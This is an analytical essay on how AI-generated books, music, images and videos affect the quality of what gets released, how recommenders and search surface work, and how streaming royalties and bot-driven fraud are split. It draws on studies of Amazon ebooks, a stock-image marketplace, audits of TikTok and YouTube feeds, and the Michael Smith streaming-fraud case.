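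If labels could predict perfectly which songs would succeed, they would already have released every hit, and each extra song would be less popular than all the earlier ones. A few listeners with unusual tastes would still gain, which is the usual "long tail" argument for online shops with unlimited shelf space. If labels predict badly, some of the songs they would have rejected turn out to be hits, so releasing more songs produces more hits, an effect known as the random long tail. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated how much listeners gain in each case when the number of songs triples. The gain was much larger when success was hard to predict, "perhaps by more than an order of magnitude".

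Researchers have since applied the argument to other forms. *The Random Long Tail and the Golden Age of Television* documents substantial growth in the number of new television shows and applies the same reasoning to their quality. In *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books*, Waldfogel concludes that the best new products improved substantially, even though revenue from recorded music fell sharply.

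Cheap distribution let more people release songs, but people still wrote and performed them, so the extra songs probably covered much the same range of quality as earlier ones. AI generators change how the work is made. If their output is worse on average, or very similar, more releases may not produce more hits.

### A worked example

Suppose people make 1,000 works whose quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds score between −1 and 1, and the best scores about 3.24 on average. Then suppose 10,000 AI-generated works are added, with a mean of −1 and the same standard deviation.

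| Work | Human works only | With 10,000 generated works |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | −3.24 | −4.85 |
| Average | 0 | −0.91 |
| 100th best | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| 10th best | 2.34 | 2.46 |
| Best | 3.24 | 3.29 |

The average falls by almost a full point, while the best hardly changes. A generated work has to be 4.24 standard deviations above the generated average to beat the score of 3.24. That happens about once in 90,000 attempts, so 10,000 attempts produce only 0.11 such works on average. A person would still make the best of all 11,000 works about four times in five.

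Generated works make more difference further down the ranking. The 100th-best work is clearly better than before, and nearly half of the top 100 are generated. Someone who reads a hundred romances a year might therefore gain quite a lot, while someone who reads only the year's most acclaimed novel would gain almost nothing.

The result at the top depends heavily on what the generator produces:

| Mean of generated works | Standard deviation | Expected number above 3.24, out of 10,000 |
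|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.0008 |
| −1 | 0.5 | practically 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| −1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 24 |
| −2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

Raising the mean quality of generated works by half a point gives about one work above 3.24, but raising the standard deviation by half a point gives 24 such works. Even if generated works were two points worse than human ones on average, two or three would score above 3.24 if their quality varied enough. A generator that reliably makes passable work would almost never produce a work above 3.24.

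The calculation treats every work as a separate attempt. Ten thousand songs made from nearly the same prompt resemble each other, so they amount to far fewer attempts. On the other hand, a Suno user who makes twenty versions and releases only her favourite raises the average quality of what she releases. Exceptional works may also be more common than a bell curve implies, which would make a large number of releases more likely to include one.

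### New books on Amazon

The most detailed evidence is about books. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel studied the roughly 10 million English-language ebooks that appeared on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. They took a random sample of about 331,000 and ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of those through the AI detector Pangram.

Monthly book releases rose from around 100,000 in 2020 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Some of the growth came before ChatGPT, as NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* gives about 120,000 a month for late 2022. From each category's busiest month in 2022 to its busiest in 2025, releases grew ninefold in travel and fivefold in self-help, but only about 30% in literature and fiction.

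Pangram found AI text in 23% of the books released in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. Excluding those books, between 1.2 and 1.5 million were released each year, about as many as the 1.3 million released in 2022. As with uploads to Deezer, AI-generated work seems to account for most of the growth, while the amount of human-made work seems to have stayed about the same.

Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever makes people buy a book. They measured it mainly by the number of ratings a book had received, adjusted to estimate how many it would have after six years. Books with AI text received 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, and their average star rating was about 0.2 stars lower. The average new book became less popular after 2022, mainly because more new books contained AI text.

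The results by rank resemble the worked example. Reimers and Waldfogel ranked the books in each category and month by ratings, then compared books at the same rank as releases grew. The growth had no detectable effect on the top 200. Below that, books at the same rank had more ratings than before. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated median five-year sales of 686 copies for a book ranked 100th and 57 for one ranked 1,000th. Most of the improvement is therefore among books with small audiences.

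They also estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. AI books raised it by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025, compared with what it would have been if readers could choose only from the year's other new books. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. By then AI books had more than doubled the number of new titles, so each AI book added little on average.

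The earlier version of the paper estimated a much larger gain, of a quarter to a half. It compared books published before and after the arrival of language models, so it attributed every change between the two periods to AI. The later method is better, but it can't produce a negative result, because this kind of model assumes that a reader can ignore an extra book without any time or effort. The 7% is an estimate of how much the additional books are worth to a reader who can find the ones she wants.

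### New and established authors

Reimers and Waldfogel also collected every book in eight small subcategories, including fantasy, economics and US travel, to follow individual authors. More than 40% of the books by authors who first published in 2023 or later contained AI text, compared with about 10% of the books by authors who were already active. Among established authors, the less successful used AI more.

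Authors with small audiences were the most likely to use AI, which explains most of the difference in popularity. In 2025, books with AI text in these subcategories had 78% fewer ratings than books without it, but only 29% fewer when the researchers compared books by the same author. That second gap was 35% in 2023. The researchers attribute the narrowing to better models, since authors' experience with AI had no clear effect.

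Some new authors publish at a rate that would be hard to explain without AI. The earlier version of the paper counted 36 authors who had first published in 2024 or 2025 and already had at least 50 books in the sample. One had 456 books, with 37 ratings in total. The other 35 authors' books had no ratings.

### Generated books among the bestsellers

Books with substantial AI text can sell less on average even when a few of them sell very well. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels through the AI detector Pangram and matched them to daily Amazon sales. They counted a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of it. These books were 20% of the sample but had only 12% of sales up to 90 days after release. They made up 10% of the books in the top 5% by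 early sales, and the most successful of them earned $643,000 from 80,431 copies, before Amazon's commission.

The share of AI books is lower than in Reimers and Waldfogel's figures partly because the sample leaves out books with almost no sales. It also covers only genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and thrillers.

By the second quarter of 2026, books with substantial AI text accounted for about 20% of sales in the sample and a growing share of the top 25 sampled books in each genre, a much easier list to get onto than Amazon's own. An AI book can also enter the top 25 without being better than the book it replaces. Similarly, in the worked example, more than a quarter of the top ten works are generated, but the 10th-best work improves only slightly.

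Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the volume of AI books dilutes the market, leaving less money for each book. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books in their data that sold in a given quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew ninefold. Much of this difference comes from the study's design, because the data include only books published since January 2023. If authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the number of books in the data would still have grown 13-fold, and older books usually sell less than new ones.

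A better comparison is what books earn around their release. Early revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres between 2023 and 2025 releases. For books with no AI text, it fell in seven, so the addition of poorly selling AI books doesn't fully explain the decline. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where early revenue for books without AI text rose 35%. AI reached that genre latest and least, which fits the argument, but one genre is weak evidence. Changing tastes could also explain the rise, and revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI was already spreading.

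Both studies rely on Pangram to identify AI-generated text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram was the only detector tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without sacrificing accuracy. But Pangram missed nearly all the fine-tuned models' passages in the blind reading test described earlier. If the most skilful publishers also use fine-tuned models, both studies may underestimate how many best-selling books are AI-generated.

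### A marketplace for images

Unlike the book studies, *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) has a comparison group. It uses data from a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labelled them, but it kept its ban on AI for images containing real brands. Goldberg and Lam sorted images into 1,840 small markets by search term, such as "road rage", and compared how the branded and unbranded markets changed. Anything that affected the whole marketplace, such as a fall in advertising, should have shown up in both.

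The table gives newer estimates from the same project, which Goldberg (2026) summarises in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*.

| Change after the marketplace allowed AI | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

Buyers evidently wanted the AI-generated images, and they bought fewer images made without AI. Total sales grew less than production, so a new image was less likely to sell than before. The quality of images made without AI rose slightly, probably because weaker artists left.

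This is the most favourable result for generated work, but the marketplace differs from Spotify or Amazon in ways that help such work. Staff review every image for technical quality and originality before it goes on sale, and buyers can use labels to filter AI images. Millions of people can play the same song, but image buyers prefer pictures that nobody else has used, so one excellent image can't serve them all and a large supply of decent ones is worth more.

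In 2025 Goldberg and Lam found that generated images made the selection more varied, but their newer analysis finds the images heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture. Goldberg says this concentration may limit their value. Artists working without AI, meanwhile, have moved into niches.

### What ratings, sales and viewing time miss

The marketplace has no star ratings, so Goldberg and Lam trained software to predict from an image's appearance whether it would sell, using sales from before AI images arrived. Given one image that sold and one that didn't, the software would score the one that sold higher about 72% of the time, which makes it useful but far from reliable. It also gives higher scores to images that look like earlier successes, so a generator trained on existing pictures could score well without making anything new.

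The number of ratings is a flawed measure of quality because it mostly measures how many people a book reached. A well-advertised mediocre novel scores higher than an excellent one that nobody has heard of. Reimers and Waldfogel compared the number of ratings with sales for older books and found a correlation of about 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after seven months. They also tried Amazon's sales rank, which gave results in the same direction. But sales rank gives most weight to recent sales, and about a fifth of the books without a rank had ratings, so people had evidently bought or borrowed them at some point. The latest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), replaces "quality" in the title with "usage", which describes the measure better.

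Average star ratings come closer to measuring readers' opinions, but they only include people who chose the book and rated it. Sales don't show whether a book disappointed its buyers. Time spent gives some idea of that, but rain sounds left on all night would score high and a great short poem would score low.

Sales are a poor measure of whether AI is producing more great books, because critics and prize juries judge books by different standards than buyers do. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each book consists of phrases of five or more words that are shared with at most five other books and found nowhere in a huge sample of the web. The average was 42% for bestsellers with substantial AI text, 37% for self-published bestsellers without any, and 19% for novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. Overlap of this kind doesn't prove copying, and originality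 is only part of literary merit, but the prize novels differ from both groups of bestsellers far more than those groups differ from each other.

### Whether human creators leave

Critics of the random long tail reply that better work helps only if people can find it. In the worked example, the number of works scoring above 1.28 rises from 100 to 213, but the chance of picking one at random falls from one in 10 to one in 52.

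Human creators may also leave. If half of the 1,000 people's works disappeared at random, the best remaining work would score about 3.14, lower than before any generated works arrived. If only the weakest half disappeared, the best score would not change. The effect on the best work therefore depends on which creators leave as well as how many.

Evidence from images suggests that some artists cut back. In the stock-image marketplace, artists working without AI reduced production by about 14% in the six months after the announcement, before the new policy took effect. Some of the later fall may come from artists who switched to AI, since their new images are no longer counted as made without it.

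Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, avoided much of that problem by studying artists who didn't adopt AI as a main tool. On Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, illustrators posted significantly less after a prominent image generator launched, while comic artists cut back less. The researchers explain that comics need consistent characters and style from one picture to the next, which made AI a weaker competitor. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks after the launch, so artists had less attention to gain by posting.

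Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who had published before language models arrived released more books from 2024 onwards, and that their output without AI stayed stable. This is compatible with falling revenue per book, because many authors write for reasons other than money and lower earnings could take a while to affect output. A novel that appeared in 2025 may have been in progress for years.

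People who stay may also put less into their work. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which professional illustrators used AI. It helped them make quick progress at first, but further effort then improved the picture less than it would have without AI. Many chose to stop earlier and accept a worse final result. If professionals do the same outside an experiment, the best human work could get worse even if nobody leaves.

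Beginners are harder to study. When a weak illustrator gives up in 2023, average quality rises, as in Goldberg and Lam's data, but she might have become very good by 2033. Studies that follow established creators also leave out people who never start.

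## How volume affects recommendation and search

People rarely pick songs or videos at random, so bulk uploads make good work harder to find only if they change what recommenders and search engines show. Uploads could change a recommender's results when it gathers candidates, tests new items on a few users, ranks items by predicted response, or learns from how users respond.

### Gathering candidates

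A service with a hundred million items can't score each one carefully for every user. Instead, fast programs pull short lists from the catalogue, and slower, more accurate software ranks the items on those lists. These programs learn mostly from what people have already watched, so they are unlikely to pick a video that nobody has seen, which is known as the cold start problem.

*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google, on an unnamed platform with billions of users, reserved one place among each user's recommendations for items that were new or had few viewers. To fill it, software compared the features of new uploads with the user's viewing history and picked the 50 closest matches.

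Bulk uploads can crowd the list because its length is fixed. If someone uploads 500 similar piano tracks for sleeping, those tracks could take most of the 50 places for a listener who plays piano music at night. A pianist's new recording that matches slightly less well would then never reach the next step. Reserving a place for new tracks doesn't prevent this, since newly generated tracks qualify too. A service can remove near-copies and cap the number of candidates from one account, but an uploader can open several accounts.

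An artist's history also helps to sort new releases. Deezer predicts who will like a new album partly from its artist and label (Briand, Bontempelli and colleagues, *Let's Get It Started*, 2024). *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation* (2026) similarly uses the artist's earlier tracks. These methods don't help an invented singer with no earlier releases or a real singer releasing her first song, so they protect established musicians much better than beginners.

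### Testing new items on a few users

The system then has to measure whether people like the new items. Wang and colleagues' software estimates how often people who see an item give it a "good click", meaning they click on it and stay for at least ten seconds. It starts every item with the same estimate, based on earlier new uploads, and adjusts it as people respond. If the starting estimate is 5% and carries the weight of 100 showings, the estimate after *n* showings and *x* good clicks is (5 + *x*) / (100 + *n*). An item that gets no good clicks in its first 100 showings falls to 2.5%.

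For each item, the software draws a random value from the range of plausible rates instead of ranking items by their estimates. A more accurate model then chooses one of the ten items with the highest draws. The range is wide for items that few people have seen, so these keep getting chances, while items that many people have ignored get fewer and fewer.

This limits the damage that one bad upload can do, but an uploader can release the same song again under a new name, and it begins at 5% like everything else. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025) suggests a remedy in a game-theory model, where a platform charges creators to enter and adds the fees to the rewards for good work. Fees would make repeated attempts expensive. However, the model assumes that the platform can observe quality, which is what the test is meant to measure.

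Suppose a music service has 17 million test plays a day to give to new tracks, and each day it receives 95,000 human tracks and 75,000 generated ones, roughly Deezer's upload numbers in April 2026. If it shared the plays equally, each human track would get 100, compared with about 179 if there were no generated tracks. The 17 million is invented, and a real service wouldn't share the plays equally.

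| What the service does | Test plays for each human track |
|---|---|
| Receives no generated tracks | 179 |
| Tests all 170,000 tracks equally | 100 |
| Screens out 80% of generated tracks before testing | 155 |
| Screens out all generated tracks before testing | 179 |
| Doesn't screen, but drops each generated track after 20 plays | 163 |

Without screening, each human track loses 44% of its test plays, and the results become less reliable. Suppose listeners usually save 10% of new tracks, but 15% of test listeners save a certain song. That difference would be statistically significant with 179 plays but not with 100, so the service might overlook a song that people like.

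Screening tracks before the test removes almost all of the loss, even if the detector makes some mistakes. At the error rates Deezer claims, the generated tracks that got through would take less than one play from each human track. The few human tracks that the detector wrongly flagged would get no test at all, which is much worse for the people who made them.

The scenario in the last row of the table doesn't require a detector. It assumes that listeners dislike every generated track enough for the service to stop testing it after 20 plays, so the tracks use only 1.5 million plays in total. If listeners like some of the tracks, a system that responds only to their behaviour will keep testing those. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether the service is trying to find songs people like or to find human musicians.

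### Ranking and learning from the result

More uploads also mean more tracks that test well by chance. If all 75,000 generated tracks were ordinary ones that 10% of listeners would save, about 5,400 would still reach a save rate of at least 15% in a test of 100 plays. Most would fall back toward 10% once more people heard them, so the overestimates would correct themselves after some more wasted recommendations.

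Clips that hold attention without satisfying anyone are harder to correct for, because a ten-second visit counts as a success in Wang and colleagues' test. Services can use stronger evidence, such as whether people save an item or return to the same creator, but this takes longer to collect.

Wang and colleagues also describe a loop in which items that have already had exposure get more. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) discusses a simulation in which repeatedly retraining a recommender strengthened its bias toward popular items. This bias would help a generated song that had already become popular.

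Google's reserved place weakened the loop. In a month-long experiment, people spent 5.5% more time on videos from small creators, while total viewing time fell by only 0.12%. Creators also uploaded more when their new videos had a better chance of being seen, and the effect grew during the month. Wang and colleagues counted the extra uploads as a benefit in 2023, but the same incentive could attract people who use a cheap generator to upload hundreds of clips.

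Spotify's recommender rarely suggested generated tracks, and learning from users seems to have led it to concentrate those tracks among a few listeners. Rareform Audio's *AI Music Slop*, a summary of Wu and colleagues' study, reports that recommendations from one generated track often led to other generated tracks, while human tracks mostly led to human tracks.

A complaint quoted in Futurism's *Eat Your Slop, Piggies* fits that pattern. A user who had never noticed AI music on Spotify played a song a friend had generated, and said his recommendations then became "all AI for my usual genres". Another subscriber found four generated songs among the first five in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised weekly playlist. GBH (2025) reports that songs by The Velvet Sundown also reached people through Discover Weekly. These cases show that generated songs got into established users' recommendations,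 but not how often this happens, because people whose playlists contained none had no reason to post about it.

In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments from January 2023 to October 2025 that mentioned "AI slop". One of the four main themes was complaints that algorithms pushed such content on people. Some users also found it entertaining. People who seek out forums about slop are probably more annoyed by it than most, so the study can indicate what kinds of complaint people have but not how common they are.

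Li and Banks also point out that platforms leave much of the filtering to users. Facebook has said it treats slop like any other content and responds to signals from users. Users can press a "Not interested" button, but earlier research suggests this often seems to have little effect. Even if the button worked perfectly, people would have to see some of the clips before they could reject them.

### Generated videos in TikTok and Instagram searches

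Search results depend less on a user's past behaviour than feeds do, which makes them easier to audit. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, searched TikTok and Instagram from new accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. They used 13 hashtags that don't refer to AI, including #health, #history, #trump and some translations. Two people independently examined the top 30 results for each search, without seeing labels or descriptions. After some practice, they disagreed on 4% of the items and settled those cases together.

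On June 16, 183 of 720 TikTok results (25%) contained generated images or video. Ten days later, 161 of 690 (23%) did. About a third of the 183 also contained other footage. The report's figures for Instagram are inconsistent, but all are below 5%.

More than 80% of the generated material on TikTok came from accounts that post mostly or only such material and largely automate its production. These accounts appear to have benefited from volume, since someone who posts hundreds of clips has more chances of getting one into the top 30 search results. Stanusch and colleagues didn't measure how many of the accounts' clips didn't reach the top 30, so their audit doesn't show whether TikTok's search favoured these accounts.

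The choice of hashtags probably raised the total. The researchers chose some topics because generated images of them, such as the Pope in a puffer jacket, had already gone viral. Many results also appeared more than once across the searches. A quarter is a reasonable estimate for these searches in that month, but not for TikTok searches in general.

### Whether ranking software prefers generated work

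Search engines could also favour generated items for reasons unrelated to how many there are. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative Ghost* by generating videos to match 1,000 real clips. For each clip, they combined 20 written descriptions into one and gave it to a video generator, in some versions along with a frame or the first half of the real clip. They then mixed the real and generated clips and had three search models find the ones that matched a description.

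A clip that a model makes from a description may fit that description better than a real clip does. To allow for this, the researchers ranked the real and generated clips separately, interleaved the two lists, and used the result as a baseline. The search models still tended to place generated clips above equivalent real ones. This tendency grew as the researchers added more generated clips to the models' training data, and it shrank when they trained the models to put real clips first.

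Researchers disagree about why text search has a similar problem. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that search models overrate text with low perplexity, which a language model can easily predict, and that chatbots tend to write such text. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found little support for that explanation when they measured predictability with the search models themselves. They attribute the bias to how developers train the search models.

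One of their tests used 300 scientific claims and a collection that contained two versions of each passage, the human original and a rewording by the language model Llama 2. Before the usual training on a large set of search questions, the search model Contriever ranked a correct human passage first for 27.7% of the claims and a correct reworded one first for 22.7%. After that training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other models began with different preferences, and training on machine-written passages produced a strong preference for machine-written text.

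Older search software that matches keywords doesn't consistently rank either generated or human-written text higher, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). The bias therefore depends on the system, and developers can change it. But a company that keeps retraining on a catalogue containing more and more generated work could strengthen the bias unintentionally.

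All these tests took place in laboratories, and the video test used generators from 2024. A real platform also uses information about who posted an item and how people reacted to it, which could easily outweigh a small preference for generated pictures. The text experiments are the closest evidence for book search, but a bookshop can also use sales and reviews, so the experiments are more relevant to new books that nobody has bought.

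### Kapwing's audits of new accounts

Kapwing's audits are the most widely quoted evidence about feeds. For its YouTube study, Kapwing opened a new account and went through the first 500 Shorts. Of these, 104 (21%) were AI-generated and 165 (33%) were "brainrot", which Kapwing defines as compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video, often made with AI. None of the first 16 fell into either category.

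Those two figures overlap, so adding them to get 54% would count some videos twice. Kapwing later described the same 104 AI-generated videos as "AI brainrot", which suggests that they are all among the 165 brainrot videos. If so, the other 61, more than a third of the brainrot videos, were not AI-generated.

Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* repeats the test on a new TikTok account. It classified 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI slop, including the first one. A subheading in the report mistakenly gives the share as "one in three". Tubefilter (2026) reports that the generated videos seemed to become more frequent further into the feed.

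The YouTube data are from October 2025 and the TikTok data from May 2026. Generated video became cheaper and more common in those seven months, so some of the difference between 21% and 59% may come from timing rather than the platforms. PPC Land dates the YouTube report to November 28, 2024, but the year must be 2025 because the report uses data from October 2025.

Kapwing also examined 10,742 videos on TikTok's pages for popular tags, in 20 categories. The table shows the highest and lowest shares.

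| TikTok category | Share classified as AI slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

Only nine of the 20 categories were above 10%. A person who uses TikTok for fashion might therefore see almost no generated video, while someone who follows history accounts sees a lot.

The new account's feed had a slightly higher share of generated video than even the Kids category. TikTok says it shows new users popular videos suited to a broad audience, so one might expect a share closer to the middle of the range. Perhaps its recommender shows more generated clips to users it has no data on. The reviewer may also have influenced the feed, because checking whether a clip is AI-generated means watching it for a while, and TikTok could treat that as a sign of interest and send more. This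 would also explain why the share seemed to rise.

The audits have other weaknesses. Each feed result comes from one account, so a second account opened the next day might have seen something different. Reviewers classified the videos by eye, so they could have missed the most realistic AI videos. Kapwing's method for TikTok counts any video with obvious AI visuals as slop, even if it was carefully made. The company also sells video tools and benefits from the publicity. Its figures describe what new users see, but most people who open YouTube or TikTok have years of viewing history.

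### The channel census

Down (2025), in *Going down the tubes*, reports that Kapwing examined 15,000 leading YouTube channels, the top 100 in every country, and found 278 that posted only AI slop. Those channels had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and earned an estimated $117 million a year.

The 278 make up less than 2% of the channels and average about 227 million views each. Kapwing reports that Pakistan had 20 such channels in its top 100, compared with 14 in Egypt, 11 in South Korea, 9 in the United States and 8 in Spain. South Korea's had the most views, at 8.45 billion. Nearly a quarter of those views went to Three Minutes Wisdom, whose videos show cute pets defeating wild animals.

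Three Minutes Wisdom had posted only 140 videos, which averaged about 14 million views each. India's Bandar Apna Dost, which shows a realistic monkey in human situations, reached 2.07 billion views with just over 500 videos. Neither channel succeeded simply by posting more than others. YouTube probably couldn't have produced these totals if most people had skipped the videos at once, but the totals do include people who did, because since March 2025 YouTube has counted a view as soon as a Short starts playing.

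The census leaves out generated channels that never became popular, so it can't be used to estimate an average uploader's chances of success. Kapwing's income figures are also rough, because they come from Social Blade, a site that estimates earnings from views, and may include income for channels that don't run advertisements.

### Children's feeds

Kapwing's most worrying results concern children. Of the 2,000 videos it checked in TikTok's Kids category, 1,147 were AI slop. On the #cartoonkids page, 97 of 100 videos were AI slop. ProPakistani's *59% of TikTok Feeds is AI Slop* (2026) gives a figure of 83% for both #cartoons and #babysong. Only about one in ten #babytok videos were AI slop, perhaps because many are filmed by parents of their own babies.

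These figures describe videos that people have tagged for children. Kapwing didn't set up a child's account or record what any child watched, although it describes the slop as "served to new users and children". Many of the people who view a tag page could be parents. A better audit would follow the autoplay queue after a popular nursery rhyme, since young children often watch whatever comes next.

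A recommender that learns from what viewers skip also works less well for two-year-olds, who may watch anything with bright colours and music. One clip in Kapwing's sample uses *Sesame Street* characters to teach counting, but the numbers don't match the cookies. An adult would notice the mistake and move on, while a toddler may watch to the end, which the recommender would record as a success.

Screening by content makes more sense here than relying on viewers' reactions. *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026) offers a way to test such screening, using AI-generated videos from platforms sorted into six kinds of risk and 26 narrower labels. The paper's method recognised the risks more accurately when it combined repeated questions about a video with expert knowledge. This is evidence that software can help reviewers, but it doesn't show how often children encounter these videos.

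### Whether people are finding less good work

Sceptics can reasonably say that discovery was already poor. Before 2023, Deezer's editors chose most of the albums in its personalised row of new releases, and Briand and colleagues write that most new releases "never got the chance to even be exposed to users". When Deezer replaced the editors' lists with its automatic system, it showed three times as many new albums each week, and people clicked on one and a half times as many. Better software can therefore make a large difference to newcomers, possibly larger than the effect of more uploads.

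A system that ranks by response should also give a low rank to what people skip. The evidence from Spotify mostly supports this, but YouTube and TikTok clearly still recommend some generated video. If viewers enjoy it, the recommenders are working as designed and the complaint is about other people's taste, but if viewers watch it and regret it, the recommenders are optimising for the wrong thing.

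Bulk uploads could still do harm, even though most uploads have always gone unheard. Suppose the share of new human artists who find an audience fell from 3% to 2%. Most would fail in either case, but a third fewer would succeed. Listeners wouldn't notice the loss because they would never have heard of the missing artists.

Upload counts and feed audits can't detect a loss like that. Stronger evidence of harm would be fewer new human artists building regular listeners, or users reporting less satisfaction with their recommendations.

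A platform could measure the effect directly with the method Wang and colleagues at Google used to test their reserved place. In an ordinary experiment, both groups of users share a catalogue, so a new song that one group discovers soon appears in the other group's recommendations and blurs the comparison. Wang and colleagues avoided this by dividing the videos as well as the users. A music service could divide its users and new human artists into two halves, add generated uploads to only one half, and count how many artists in each gained listeners after their test plays ended.

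Tidal's ban will allow a rougher comparison from December 9. If generated uploads have been crowding out beginners, more new human artists should find listeners once the uploads stop. But so few of Tidal's tagged tracks had any plays that they can't have used up many test plays, so any improvement may be too small to notice.

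## How generated tracks and fake plays affect pay

Most music streaming services don't pay a fixed price per play. They set aside part of their income each month and divide it among tracks according to their share of all streams, an arrangement called a pro-rata pool:

payment to a track = pool × (the track's streams ÷ all counted streams)

An artist whose songs get 1% of the streams gets 1% of the money. According to *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), a US Department of Justice indictment in a streaming fraud case, services generally fund one pool to pay performers and record companies for recordings and a separate pool to pay songwriters and publishers.

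The tens of thousands of generated tracks that reach Deezer and Tidal each day affect royalties only if people or bots play them, because an unplayed track earns nothing. Royalties come from a pool whose size depends on subscriptions and advertising, so each extra play makes every other play worth slightly less.

### Dilution and theft

When real listeners play generated songs, those songs take a share of the royalty pool and shrink everyone else's. A hit by a new human singer does the same, and few musicians would call that unfair. The artists' groups behind "Say No To Suno" object to losing royalties to generated songs because developers trained the generators on musicians' work. Michigan Public quotes their complaint about artists "from whose music this slop is derived".

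In streaming fraud, bots or paid accounts play tracks to collect royalties for music nobody chose to hear. The law firm Venable's *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026) argues that the main danger is the pairing of automated content with "automated attention", rather than the abundance of music by itself.

Suppose a service pays out a pool of $100 million for 10 billion streams, so each stream earns one cent. Generated tracks receive 2% of the streams, or 200 million, and 85% of those are fake. If the service pays for every play, generated tracks earn $2 million. If it finds and removes all 170 million fake plays, generated tracks have 30 million of the remaining 9.83 billion streams, or about 0.3%, and earn about $305,000.

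| | Service pays for every play | Service misses half the fake plays | Service removes all fake plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted streams of generated tracks | 200 million | 115 million | 30 million |
| All counted streams | 10 billion | 9.915 billion | 9.83 billion |
| Paid for fake plays | $1,700,000 | $857,000 | $0 |
| Paid for genuine plays of generated tracks | $300,000 | $303,000 | $305,000 |
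| Paid for a musician's 1 million streams | $10,000 | $10,086 | $10,173 |

If the service misses half the fake plays, generated tracks receive $1.16 million, nearly four times what they would receive if it caught every fake play. About three quarters of the $1.16 million goes to fraudsters.

Without any plays of generated tracks, the musician in the last row would have earned $10,204. Genuine plays of those tracks cost her about $31, and fake plays cost her up to $173. These figures assume that people played the generated songs in addition to hers. Each time someone played one instead of hers, she lost a whole cent. Dilution would also matter much more if generated songs became popular. If they made up 10% of genuine streams, they would take a tenth of the pool even if the service caught every bot.

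### How much of the fraud involves generated tracks

In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks on Deezer were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. Deezer says it doesn't pay for the fraudulent streams it detects.

Deezer flagged 85% of plays of generated tracks as fake. Even if all the others were fake too, it would have missed only 15% of the fake plays of these tracks. It could be missing a larger proportion of the fake plays of other music.

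Generated tracks have a high fraud rate partly because so few people play them. If bots account for 85 of every 100 plays and genuine plays triple from 15 to 45, the rate falls to 65% even though the number of fake plays stays the same.

Most of the fraud on Deezer appears to involve tracks that aren't fully generated. Generated tracks receive between 1% and 3% of all streams, so if 85% of those are fake, they amount to between 0.9% and 2.6% of all streams. Fake plays make up 8% of all streams, so the remaining 5.4 to 7.1 percentage points must come from music that Deezer doesn't classify as fully generated. On these figures, if Deezer deleted every generated track, it would still have at least two thirds of its fake plays, and the people running the bots could switch to other recordings.

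The exact split is uncertain because the figures don't all cover the same months. But it makes sense that fraud is common outside AI music, because royalties aren't the only motive. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) explains that people also buy fake plays to make a track look more popular than it is.

### Why Michael Smith needed so many songs

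Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran bots on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music from 2017 to 2024. In October 2017 he emailed himself a calculation, which prosecutors quote in the indictment. He had 1,040 bot accounts that could each play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 streams in total. At half a cent a stream, they would earn about $1.2 million a year.

Each account would bring in about $95 a month, far more than a subscription cost. In a pro-rata pool, an account that plays music all day can direct much more money to the tracks it plays than its subscription adds to the pool. Smith cut his costs further by putting the bots on family plans. He paid for the accounts with debit cards in false names, which he funded with $1.3 million of the proceeds between about 2020 and 2023.

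Deezer has tried to limit this kind of fraud by counting a user's first 1,000 streams in full and paying much less for any beyond that, according to *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025). One of Smith's bots would have passed 1,000 streams on its second day.

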